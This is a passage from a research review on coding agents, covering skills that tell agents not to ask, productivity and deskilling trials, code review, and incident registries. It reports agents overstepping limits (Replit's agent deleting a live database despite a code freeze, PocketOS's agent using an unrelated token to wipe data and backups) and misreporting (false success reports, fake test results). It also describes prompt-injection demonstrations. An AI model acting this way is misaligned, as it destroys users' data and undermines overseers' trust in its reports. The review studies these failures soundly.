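| Ran a command wrongly | Used an incorrect file path | 3% |

False reports of success especially affect people who check only at the end. A developer who skims the agent's summary is relying on its account of its own work, which was wrong in nearly a quarter of these episodes. Most correction does seem to come late. Tang and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of one of their two datasets, in which users interrupted the agent in 5% of interactions but objected to its output in 41% of turns.

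In about 90% of the episodes, the developer lost only effort or trust. Another 8% did damage that was easy to reverse, and 11 episodes did damage that was hard to reverse, such as deleting work that nobody had saved elsewhere. These figures are approximate because the language model's severity labels matched the experts' labels only 64% of the time. The low damage doesn't prove the agents were safe on their own, since in every one of these episodes a person noticed something and objected.

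It is harder to say how often users had to correct an agent for it to recover, because only 1,504 episodes (9%) had a resolution in the log. Of those, the agent fixed the problem after the user objected in 91%, the user took over in 6%, and the agent corrected itself in 3%. The other 14,614 episodes may have ended differently. The percentages also probably understate self-correction, because mistakes that an agent fixed before anybody complained would not have been counted.

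The same problem makes the trend over time hard to interpret. Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of episodes per user message fell, while broken instructions and false reports made up a growing share of episodes. The fall could have occurred because agents improved or because users stopped objecting. Researchers would have to look for errors that users missed to tell which explanation is right.

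### Instructions that tell agents not to ask

Sometimes an agent skips asking its user a question because of an instruction the user never wrote. Many agents can load skills, which are reusable packages of instructions for a kind of task, such as publishing a new version of a program. Developers widely share and copy skills, so a line that one author wrote for convenience can guide agents at many firms.

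In *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask*, Sanko and Tian (2026) examined 1.53 million distinct English-language skills from public GitHub projects. About 88,000 skills, or 5.8%, contained at least one instruction that loosened human control over the agent, while 16.9% contained at least one that tightened it. To find these instructions, Sanko and Tian searched for 36 patterns of wording, such as "without asking", which matched about 1.37 million passages. They labelled 2,097 passages by hand, with a language model as a second coder for 1,000 of them, and trained a classifier to label the rest.

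In the hand-labelled sample, 27% of the loosening instructions told the agent to skip confirmation, for example by going ahead without asking the user. Another 34% used an option that makes a program skip its own questions. Many of these are mundane, such as answering "yes" in advance when installing a package. A further 16% told the agent not to stop. About 70% of all the loosening instructions applied unconditionally, rather than only in, say, an automated test system.

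Instructions that loosen oversight were more common in skills that can do more damage. Among skills with similar amounts of language about oversight, Sanko and Tian found that those that ran shell commands, installed packages or used administrator rights had 1.7 to 1.8 times the odds of containing a loosening instruction. About 12,500 skills combined such an instruction with administrator rights, destructive commands or running downloaded code directly.

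The counts are probably too low. On a test set, 30% of the passages that the classifier marked as loosening were marked wrongly, but it missed 39% of the real ones. The search patterns that selected passages for the classifier also missed many loosening instructions. A separate check suggested that they found only about a third, although with a wide margin of error.

A skill can't by itself switch off a prompt that the agent's software enforces, but it can remove a check that only another instruction required, or direct the agent to a command that avoids the prompt. The study covers the text of skills, so it doesn't show how often agents followed instructions that loosened oversight or whether any harm resulted. Still, trust and tiredness may not be the only explanations for reduced oversight, because someone using a copied skill may never have decided to stop being asked for approval. Few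 people seem to remove such instructions. About 93% of edited copies left the original's instructions on oversight unchanged, and 960 wordings accounted for half of all the loosening that the researchers found.

### What the toolmaker can and cannot see

The developer of a coding agent has a detailed record of what happens in its product. Anthropic can tell when a user switched on auto-approve, how long the agent ran and when somebody interrupted it. But it cannot tell from an approval click whether the user read the request, or from an uninterrupted turn whether the user was watching closely or away.

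The developer also can't follow the work after it leaves the product. Anthropic says it does not observe real-world outcomes, including whether people used the code from a session or threw it away. In its analysis, strong evidence of a session's success included passing tests or a thank-you from the user. If Tarnfield's tests had passed while they wiped the orders, the developer could have recorded the session as a success.

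Records of other companies' agents contain even less information. Anthropic estimated that 80% of tool calls came from agents with some safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval, and that 73% had a person involved in some way. When it checked such estimates, it found that Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, so the true figures may be lower.

Privacy rules kept its researchers from reading the underlying conversations, so they relied on Claude to classify them. To protect customers, their system also dropped any group of similar actions that came from too few of them, which could hide a new hazard while only a handful of firms have encountered it. Firms could compare their agents' actions with what happened afterwards if they kept the records, but only 20% of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed said they logged or audited what their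 agents did.

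## Experiments and field studies on skill, quality and review

Researchers test whether programmers who work with agents are losing skill or producing worse code by comparing people or projects that use AI with others that don't. Some of the best comparisons involve assistants, which offer suggestions for a person to act on, rather than agents, and some of the evidence on skill comes from studies of doctors.

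### How much time people think they save

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial that METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, ran between February and June 2025. Sixteen programmers listed 246 real jobs on large open-source projects to which they had contributed for an average of five years. They forecast how long each job would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each job to be done either with any AI tools the programmer chose, or none, or under a ban on generative AI. When AI was allowed, most programmers used Cursor, a code editor with a chat assistant and an agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

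Jobs took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed that it had cut it by 20%. They misjudged the effect of AI even though they had a fair idea of which jobs were long. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at 0.64 for jobs with AI and 0.59 for jobs without it.

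Screen recordings suggest where the time went. With AI, programmers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, checking the output and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. They also knew their projects very well, including unwritten conventions unavailable to the AI. Becker and colleagues warn that the trial was too small to confirm any one of these causes, and that the result may not hold for unfamiliar code or later models.

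For harms that develop slowly, the programmers' misjudgment of their own speed matters more than the 19% slowdown itself. A change in speed is probably easier for a programmer to notice than a gradual loss of skill, yet these programmers were wrong even about whether they had sped up or slowed down. A firm that asks its staff whether an agent is harming them may get an equally confident wrong answer.

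### Why METR could not simply repeat the trial

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code and Codex. The trial covered more than 800 tasks and 57 programmers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial. METR (2026) reports that AI cut task time by 18% for the returning programmers and by 4% for the new ones. The confidence intervals run from a 38% cut to a 9% increase for the returning programmers and from a 15% cut to a 9% increase for the new ones, so AI may have had no effect on either group.

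METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI. Programmers who ran several agents at once had trouble saying how long each task took.

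A trial can understate how much time AI saves if participants leave out the jobs where it helps most. Suppose a programmer has ten jobs that would each take ten hours unaided. AI saves one hour on each of eight jobs and eight hours on each of the other two, for a total of 24 hours out of 100. If she keeps those two jobs out of the trial, the researchers see a saving of eight hours out of 80, or 10%.

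The first trial had a milder form of this problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant recalls leaving out tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk having to do without AI. The 19% slowdown is still a fair estimate for the tasks developers submitted, because these were randomly assigned afterwards, but it doesn't apply to those they held back. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) explored how much selection might matter in the second trial, and estimated a speedup of about 20% under assumptions that deliberately favoured AI.

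METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, and trials that assign each participant to work either with or without AI throughout. The second design would stop participants from choosing which tasks to include, but might deter even more people from joining. In May, METR (2026) ran a survey instead, which it described as a "flawed but useful complement" to other evidence. Its main worry was that people struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately, as its first trial had shown.

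### Learning with an assistant

Experts can lose a skill through lack of practice, and beginners may never acquire it. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied how people learn something new with an AI assistant. They randomly divided 52 people who wrote Python code at least once a week into two groups of 26. Both groups had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks using Trio, a package of ready-made code that none of them had used. One group had a chat assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could write the whole solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

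According to Anthropic, where Tamkin works, the group with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group averaged 67%. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. Either way, the difference is about 0.74 standard deviations. With only 52 participants, the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 1.3 standard deviations, so the true loss could be slight or very large. The assistant didn't save a statistically significant amount of time.

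The two groups' scores differed most on questions about finding errors in code, a skill that people need to supervise an agent. Participants without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them alone, and Shen and Tamkin think this is how they learned. Scores in the AI group varied greatly depending on how participants had used the assistant.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Average score |
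|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Started with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it check and fix their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

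The people who asked the assistant only about concepts took 2.5 minutes longer than those who handed it all the work, and they scored 26 points higher. But these groups were tiny, and people chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may already have been keener to learn.

Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning further, because users don't have to think about what to ask, but their experiment didn't test this. It also measured learning within about an hour, in people the researchers told to finish as fast as possible. Someone who uses Trio at work for six months may catch up. Like METR, the researchers struggled to keep participants from using AI. In their first pilot study, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without it used it anyway, and clearer warnings in the second pilot reduced this only to about 25%.

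### Doctors before and after AI

Researchers have studied colonoscopy to find out whether experts lose a skill they already have when they use AI. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, looking for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. The AI in these studies marks suspicious spots on the screen but leaves every decision to the doctor, so it is an assistant rather than an agent.

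Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and worked at four Polish centres. The centres introduced the AI in late 2021 and then switched it on or off according to the date, so the researchers could compare the doctors' unaided examinations in the three months before its introduction with those in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 unaided examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after. The confidence interval for the six-point fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points.

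Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of AI from anything else that changed in the same months. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists and did nearly twice as many examinations. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex and still found the fall in detection, but they didn't know why 37% of the patients had come and had no record of how long the doctors spent looking. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, lists seasonal variation as another possible cause.

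Regression to the mean may also have contributed. A group with an unusually good result tends to do less well next time, even if nothing has changed, because the first result was partly luck. The five women among the doctors started at 37.5% and the 14 men at 25.2%, and both groups ended at 22.4%. The better performers could have lost more skill, or luck could have raised their results in the earlier quarter.

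When the AI was on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, which is also below the earlier 28.4%, although this smaller fall could be chance. The rates with and without AI would both drop if the later patients had fewer adenomas, or if the doctors had become worse at finding them and the AI made up for only part of the loss. The results with AI therefore don't establish which explanation is right.

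In a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors may have shifted their attention to other parts of the examination, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. They don't consider that harmful as long as hospitals preserve the skills that doctors need when the AI is off or wrong. Budzyń and two colleagues replied that they intended their study to generate hypotheses, not to provide definitive conclusions.

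*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a Norwegian trial, found no lasting loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp (a growth) of any type at least 5 mm across. The six experienced doctors found one in 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2% of examinations in the three phases. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell back to 36.3% without it. After the researchers adjusted for which doctors had done the examinations, the less experienced group's final rate was not significantly different from its starting rate.

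The Norwegian doctors had stopped using the AI completely by the last phase, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once the AI is gone. That would be less reassuring for a hospital that keeps using AI and has an outage than for one that stops using it. Their trial also doesn't rule out a lasting loss, since the interval for the experienced doctors includes a 24% fall in the odds of finding a polyp.

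### Adding a comparison group

A comparison group would answer some of the objections to the Polish study. Suppose that four similar centres without AI had seen their rate fall from 28% to 24% over the same months, because the end of screening had changed the patients everywhere. That four-point fall is an estimate of what would have happened at the centres with AI anyway. Subtracting it from their six-point fall leaves two points that AI would account for.

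This method is called difference-in-differences because it subtracts one group's change from another's. It assumes that without AI the groups would have changed by the same amount, though they can start at different levels. If the centres with AI had also taken far more patients from their waiting lists than the others, the two-point estimate would be wrong too.

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) compares open-source projects that adopted Cursor with similar projects that didn't. Adoption increased the pace of work in the short term and made the code more complex, which generally means harder to follow and change. The code was still 9% more complex after adjusting for differences in the projects' size and pace. Adopting projects also accumulated warnings from automatic checking tools, mostly because they had more code, and Cursor had no significant effect on these warnings after adjusting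 for size.

Complexity and warnings both slowed later work, but complexity would have to increase roughly threefold, or warnings fivefold, to cancel the initial gain in speed. The extra 9% would therefore offset only a small part of that gain. Some of the comparison projects may have been using other AI tools, which would make Cursor's effect look smaller than it was, though a check suggested that this made little difference. A more serious problem is that a team may adopt Cursor just as it begins an ambitious expansion, which would make the code more complex anyway. Cursor also combines an assistant with an agent, so the study can't show which was responsible.

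### Review under a flood of code

Programmers usually submit a change to shared code as a pull request, which colleagues can review before accepting it into the main version. Review is a main defence against bad code, whether a person or an AI wrote it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had set a target of doubling output. AI eventually wrote about 90% of the pull requests, which implies that the developers were using agents rather than assistants. The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its level in early 2025, but the number of reviewers rose only 1.5 times.

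The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The total number of pull requests also grew, which further increased the number with no human review. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, about 11 had no human review. If the later figures all describe the same months, that 100 had grown to 310, of which about 99 had no human review, nine times as many.

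Reviewers accepted AI-written changes as often as others, and developers didn't reverse merged changes more often. Both results are encouraging, but the acceptance rate is weak evidence of quality because fewer people at the company were reading the changes and some were approved automatically. The reversal rate is better evidence, but it reflects only faults that somebody noticed and fixed by undoing the whole change. A programmer who finds a fault months later will often correct it without reversing the change.

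AI-written changes were larger, with a median of 66 lines compared with 41, and took about 22% longer to complete, even after the researchers adjusted for size. By contrast, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in open-source projects, changes people made with AI closed faster than others, mostly without explicit review. About two-thirds of these AI-assisted changes came from people who weren't regular owners of the code, and they passed with less scrutiny than changes from core members. The two results are consistent if AI-written code takes longer to review properly and many open-source projects don't attempt a proper review.

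The people who use AI most may have been getting little review already. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects at 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI, and the rate for those that did was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the figures were weighted by contributor, which suggests that it came from a small number of very prolific people. People reviewed less than 30% of pull requests from what the paper calls fleet operators, but the rate for this group was only about 50% in early 2024, before agents came into use. Comparing AI-written changes with others would wrongly attribute that earlier difference to agents.

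Whether less review does harm depends on which changes people skip. Skipping a spelling correction does little harm. But if reviewers have so much to review that they skim everything, they may miss dangerous changes, much as people who get too many approval prompts stop reading them. None of these three studies separates risky changes from trivial ones.

### More code, but few more releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub. They compared developers before and after they started using an AI tool with similar developers who hadn't started. Commits, which are saved changes to code, rose by 40% with autocomplete, 140% with agents that work alongside a programmer, and 180% with agents that work on their own.

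Releases of finished software rose by only about 30%. Across four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total app use did not. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to human bottlenecks. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, so extra AI is a poor replacement for missing human work.

The standard formula for combining two inputs shows how strong this limit is. With an elasticity of 0.25, and assuming for simplicity that AI effort (A) and human effort (H) count equally, output is (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3). If both start at 1 and AI effort rises to 2.8 while human effort stays the same, output rises by 24%. Even unlimited AI effort would raise it by only 26%. The actual numbers will differ, but the formula shows why the gain in releases can be so much smaller than the gain in code.

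A firm in this position has a strong reason to remove the bottleneck, and the company with the output target did so by bypassing its human reviewers. A bottleneck can therefore protect customers even though it disappoints the firm. Unchanged app use is harder to interpret, because the new apps may be poor or people may already spend as much time on apps as they want.

### Where the results conflict

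One study found that AI made programmers 19% slower, and another found that they produced 180% more with it. Much of this conflict comes from what the researchers measured. In METR's first trial, programmers with AI wrote 47% more lines of code per hour they had expected a job to take, even though the jobs took longer. Counting lines in that trial would have shown a large gain. Commit counts have a similar weakness, because a programmer can split the same work into more commits.

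The results also depend on which developers are included in the average. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) analysed 30 million commits by 160,000 developers and estimated that AI had increased output by only 3.6%. That figure is an average over all developers, including those who hardly used AI, while Demirer and colleagues measured the effect on people who adopted a particular tool.

Newer models and tools explain part of the difference, but how much is still unknown. The ten programmers who took part in both METR trials went from an estimated slowdown to an estimated speedup, which suggests real improvement, though they chose which tasks to submit both times. The larger effect of agents in the GitHub data also suggests improvement. But those developers chose when to adopt an agent, and someone about to start a big project has more reason to do so.

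The kind of work matters too. METR's first trial was a difficult test for AI because its programmers already knew their own code very well. Shen and Tamkin's participants knew nothing about Trio, so the assistant could help them more, but they also had more to learn and could miss more of it. The results on skill don't really conflict with the results on speed, because a tool can help someone finish one task while they learn less for the next.

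### How long a loss of skill might take

Shen and Tamkin observed people for about an hour, and Budzyń and colleagues compared two three-month periods. The longest follow-up is a study by Okumura and colleagues, which Pedersen and colleagues describe. Over three years, doctors' unaided detection didn't decline after their hospital introduced AI, and the best performers kept improving. But doctors also improve with ordinary practice, which could have hidden some loss of skill.

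Three years is a short time to judge whether a profession is losing a skill. Checking asbestos workers after three years would have missed nearly all their lung disease, and nobody knows the equivalent delay for skill. The Polish doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience, and people with that much practice may take a long time to become noticeably worse. They also kept doing colonoscopies themselves, with AI highlighting areas on the screen. Programmers who hand a whole job to an agent stop practising that job, so even a reassuring result from colonoscopy may not apply to them.

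The people most at risk may be those who start their careers with agents, and a before-and-after comparison is impossible for them. Tarnfield's junior programmer joined after the firm had adopted the agent. If she can't repair the search unaided in five years, the firm will have no earlier measurement to show whether she ever could.

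## Case reports and incident registries

Sudden harm is easier to document than a slow loss of skill because it happens on a particular date, often leaves a log, and leads some of the people affected to publish accounts. These accounts can establish what an agent had access to and what it did. Most come from people or companies with a stake, such as a customer who has lost data or a company defending its product.

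### Replit and the SaaStr database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the business software community SaaStr, was trying out Replit, a platform where an agent builds and runs software from a user's descriptions. According to an article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* on blogs.ua.es, he had spent nine days having the agent build a front end, the part users see, for a database of business contacts. He built everything on Replit, including the database.

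The agent could run commands on the live database while it was still developing the app. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, an instruction to change nothing, and had told the agent to show him every proposed change first, but it deleted the live data anyway. Fortune (2025) reported the loss of records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

The main missing safeguard was a separate database for development. The freeze evidently did not block the agent's commands. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion in a post quoted by SFist (2025), called it "unacceptable" and offered Lemkin a refund. Tom's Hardware reported that he also told customers Replit had begun separating development and live databases automatically.

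Replit recovered the data, although the agent had written that nobody could undo the deletion and Lemkin apparently believed it. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback feature that covered database changes. According to the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page, the agent also reportedly produced false test results and fake data.

Lemkin asked the agent why it had done this, and many news stories quoted its reply that it had "panicked". That reply is poor evidence of the cause, because a model generates such an explanation afterwards from the text of the conversation, and this agent had just been wrong about the rollback. The events are well established because the customer and the company agree on them, but why the agent ran the commands is not.

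### PocketOS and the nine-second deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. In April 2026 its founder, Crane, reported in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that Cursor, running the model Claude Opus 4.6, had deleted the company's live database and its backups in nine seconds with a single request.

The agent was working in staging, a test copy of the system, when it found login details that didn't match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company. The volume held the live data. To delete it, the agent used a token, a string of characters that serves as a password for software. According to a summary of Crane's post on bubbles.town, the token was created to manage web addresses, and the agent found it in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had not realised that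 the token could also delete storage.

TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports Crane's complaint that Railway asked for no confirmation, kept the backups on the same volume as the data, and issued tokens that worked in both the test copy and the live system. A token that worked only in the test copy would have protected the live data. With backups stored elsewhere, PocketOS could have restored the data quickly after the deletion. The damage came from a combination of ordinary faults, much as in the accidents that Perrow studied.

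PocketOS first had to rebuild what it could by hand. The Verge's later note, *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"*, reports that the data was eventually recovered and warns that some details of the story came from the chatbot itself. Crane could check for himself that the database was gone, so that part of his account is fairly reliable. But because he had customers to answer to, he had a reason to stress the failings of Cursor and Railway over his own firm's decision to keep a powerful token in a file.

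### The AWS outage and Amazon's account

In mid-December 2025, Cost Explorer, the service that shows Amazon Web Services (AWS) cloud customers what they are spending, stopped working in a region of mainland China. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* puts the interruption at about 13 hours.

The *Financial Times* later reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes to the system. CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* relays that the agent reportedly chose to delete and recreate the environment it was working in. The engineers' instructions to the agent are not public.

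Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said that a role, meaning a set of permissions, had been set up incorrectly, and argued that the same thing could happen with any tool or with a manual change. It added that the event affected one service in one of 39 regions and that no customer had enquired about it. In a fuller statement to The Decoder, AWS said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, and that AWS had since required a colleague's review for access to live systems. Neither Amazon nor the newspaper's sources reported any lost data. The accounts don't explain how engineers restored the service.

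Both versions could be accurate, because the deletion required both the excessive permissions and the agent's decision to delete the environment. Whether the agent's choice mattered depends on what engineers with the same permissions and task would have done. If most would have made a small repair, using an agent contributed to the outage, but if most would also have rebuilt the environment, Amazon's explanation is sufficient.

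Outsiders can't answer that without seeing the task and the log of commands. Amazon sells both Kiro and the service that failed, so it has a strong interest in attributing the failure to something other than AI. The newspaper's sources, meanwhile, were anonymous. The new review rule doesn't settle the question, because it would make sense under either explanation.

### A disputed deletion in Sweden

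In October 2026, about five weeks before its premiere, the Swedish series *The Challenge Sverige* lost its entire edited season. The newspaper *Aftonbladet*, citing anonymous sources, reported that the production company, Mastiff, had given an AI agent access to its server and that the agent had erased the season. Nobody has said publicly what the agent was supposed to do.

The broadcaster, TV4, changed its account during the day, according to The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge*. It first confirmed a technical failure and said it knew nothing about any AI. Its programme director, Mia Lindqvist, then denied that an AI agent had acted on its own and said the main problem was Mastiff's failed backup. By mid-afternoon TV4 attributed the loss to "the human factor" at Mastiff, not AI. Mastiff's chief executive declined to comment. TV4's own newsroom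 had earlier repeated the claim about an agent, according to Observator News' *Un sezon întreg al unui reality-show, pierdut înainte de premieră*.

The raw footage survived, so editors can cut the season again from it, but several hundred days of work are gone and TV4 has postponed the premiere from 22 November to 2027. The loss was so large because the backup failed, regardless of who deleted the files.

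TV4's last statement ruled out AI, and the only evidence that an agent was involved is anonymous. The phrase "human factor" alone doesn't clearly exclude an agent, because giving an agent too much access is also a human error. Wang and colleagues treated the report as contradicted by its sources and left it out of their counts. A less careful collector might have counted it, since Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* attributes the deletion to an agent in its headline and gives the broadcaster's finding only in the text.

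### Why 24% is not a failure rate

Single cases can't show which kinds of failure are common, so researchers have begun to collect them. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, catalogued 487 events disclosed between 2022 and early September 2026. They found 602 candidates in 17 kinds of source, such as security advisories, court records and the press, and merged 115 duplicates.

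Besides incidents, the registry includes 285 records in which researchers had reported a weakness to a company or demonstrated an attack. Only five of these involved actual harm. In one demonstration, researchers showed that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, send out a user's data without the user clicking on the message. Kumar and colleagues recorded this as demonstrated, not realised, because nobody had documented harm to a customer.

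The analysis of what agents do covers only the 336 records in the catalogue in which a generative AI system itself acted. It excludes physical machines, cases where a person acted on an AI's answer, and cases where the AI was only the target. Harm was realised in 81 of these records (24%), meaning that a real party suffered a real consequence.

The registry contains only published cases, so it lacks the denominator needed to calculate a failure rate, and this figure does not mean that an agent has a one-in-four chance of doing harm. The registry also seldom includes small failures. Tarnfield, for example, had no reason to announce the orders it lost and restored.

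The 24% also depends on how much security researchers publish. If they released another 100 demonstrations, the share would fall to 81 of 436, or 19%, even if the agents in use were no safer. A single security blog supplied 75 of the 336 records, none with realised harm. Without that blog the share is 31%, and without the ten largest sources it is 40%.

### Autonomy and how cases become public

Kumar and colleagues also labelled each record by the most independent action the agent took. An assistant acts while answering a user's request, and an approval-gated agent waits for a person to confirm an important action. A semi-autonomous agent takes several important actions on its own within an assigned task, as Replit's did. A fully autonomous agent keeps running with nobody checking each action. The share of records with realised harm rises steeply from approval-gated to fully autonomous agents.

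The registry's counts show why this pattern is hard to interpret. In the table, "field records" are attacks observed in use and failures that involved no attacker. The remaining records come from researchers' disclosures and demonstrations.

| Level of autonomy | Records | With realised harm | Share that came from researchers | Field records with realised harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 83 | 8% | 92% | 6 of 7 |
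| Approval-gated | 25 | 8% | 92% | 2 of 2 |
| Semi-autonomous | 169 | 24% | 69% | 40 of 52 |
| Fully autonomous | 59 | 54% | 44% | 30 of 33 |

Nearly all the records about assistants come from researchers, whose demonstrations rarely hurt anyone. More than half of the records about fully autonomous agents come from the field, where an event usually becomes public because it did damage. Among field records alone, the share involving harm is high at every level of autonomy and does not rise steadily. Much of the apparent effect of autonomy is therefore confounding from how cases became public.

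Autonomy may still be dangerous. An agent that acts without approval has more chances to do damage in ordinary use, so autonomy could be one reason why a case reaches the registry from the field. If so, comparing only field records would hide part of autonomy's effect. To measure that effect, researchers would have to give agents the same tasks at different levels of autonomy, or count failures per task at each level. They can't do either with a registry of published cases.

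The registry is more useful for finding gaps in safety tests. Kumar and colleagues compared it with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases for agents, and found that every test case involved an attacker's hidden instruction. An agent could therefore pass them all and still wipe a database while fixing a search box. The full registry holds 92 failures that involved no attacker, 87 of which caused actual harm.

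### Harm without an attacker

Wang and colleagues used a narrower definition for their catalogue, part of a project called ROGUE-AI. An agent had to act through a tool, and the action had to cause harm or achieve an attacker's goal. They excluded research prototypes and cases in which the agent did what a malicious owner wanted. Of the 253 reports they gathered from January 2025 to October 2026, 199 were eligible.

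Only 72 of these involved harm to real people or organisations outside a test or demonstration. Another 89 were attacks that researchers demonstrated on products, 28 came from developers' own evaluations, and 10 were attack campaigns described in threat reports.

The demonstrated attacks and the cases of real harm had different causes. Prompt injection was used in 76 of the 89 demonstrated attacks, but in two of the 72 cases of real harm. In 62 of the 72, there was no attacker. The most common causes were acting on the wrong target, such as the live database instead of a copy (23 cases), and taking a serious step that a person would normally have had to approve (21). Data loss was the most frequent harm (32 cases), ahead of data disclosure and escapes from a restricted environment (ten each).

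Some of this difference may reflect underreporting of attacks, since people might never notice a prompt injection that only copies data. The catalogue is good evidence that agents often do harm without an attacker, but weaker evidence that attacks are rare.

The two collections also differ in the share of failures that happened without an attacker. In the narrowed registry of Kumar and colleagues, 34 of the 81 cases of realised harm (42%) were failures without an attacker, and 44 were attacks in the field. The corresponding share in the catalogue of Wang and colleagues is 86%. The most likely reason is that the registry has a category for misuse, while Wang and colleagues left out malicious owners and counted attack campaigns separately. Adding the ten campaigns back lowers their figure only to 76%, so other differences, such as the registry's earlier start, probably matter too.

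### Why reports rose so fast in 2026

In Wang and colleagues' catalogue, eligible incidents without an attacker rose from 13 in 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026. This is a sevenfold increase in the monthly rate, from about 1.1 to 7.7. Incidents with an attacker rose from 50 to 59, an increase of about 40% in the monthly rate.

The number of published incidents is the number of tasks agents do, multiplied by the failure rate and by the share of failures that somebody publishes. If published incidents rose 7.1-fold in 2026 and people were twice as likely to publish a failure, the failure rate would have risen by about 18% if agents did three times as many tasks, but fallen by 29% if they did five times as many.

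Use of agents certainly grew. McKinsey's survey found that the share of large organisations scaling agents rose from 27% to 40% in a year, an increase of about half. Total use may have grown by more than that, because the survey figure counts organisations, and each may also have given its agents far more to do.

The share of incidents made public probably grew too. An agent that deletes something can now make international news, as the Swedish case did even though the agent's role was in doubt. Developers have also begun to publish what their agents did in internal tests, including actions that sometimes affected outside systems. Of the 90 incidents without an attacker in the two years, 27 came from such tests. If developers published most of these in 2026, greater openness accounts for a good part of the increase.

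Searching late in 2026 may also have favoured recent events, because a post about a lost folder soon becomes hard to find. The same searches found a smaller rise in attacks than in accidents, which suggests that the timing doesn't fully explain the rise in accidents. But security researchers usually publish attacks in permanent advisories, so old attacks may have been easier to find than old accidents.

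The failure rate could have risen or fallen. Better models make fewer mistakes on a given task, but organisations now give agents longer tasks and wider permissions. A developer could separate these effects by comparing failures per million sessions in both years for the same kind of task with the same access.

### What users notice and recover

User complaints include many failures too small for the press to cover. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) studied 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing their access to files. Most of the reports (205) were issues on GitHub, where users report faults to a tool's makers. The rest came from social media, forums, blogs and a government database of software vulnerabilities. The researchers confirmed harm in 158 reports, found a demonstrated attack in 49, and classed the other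 83 as weaknesses with no demonstrated effect.

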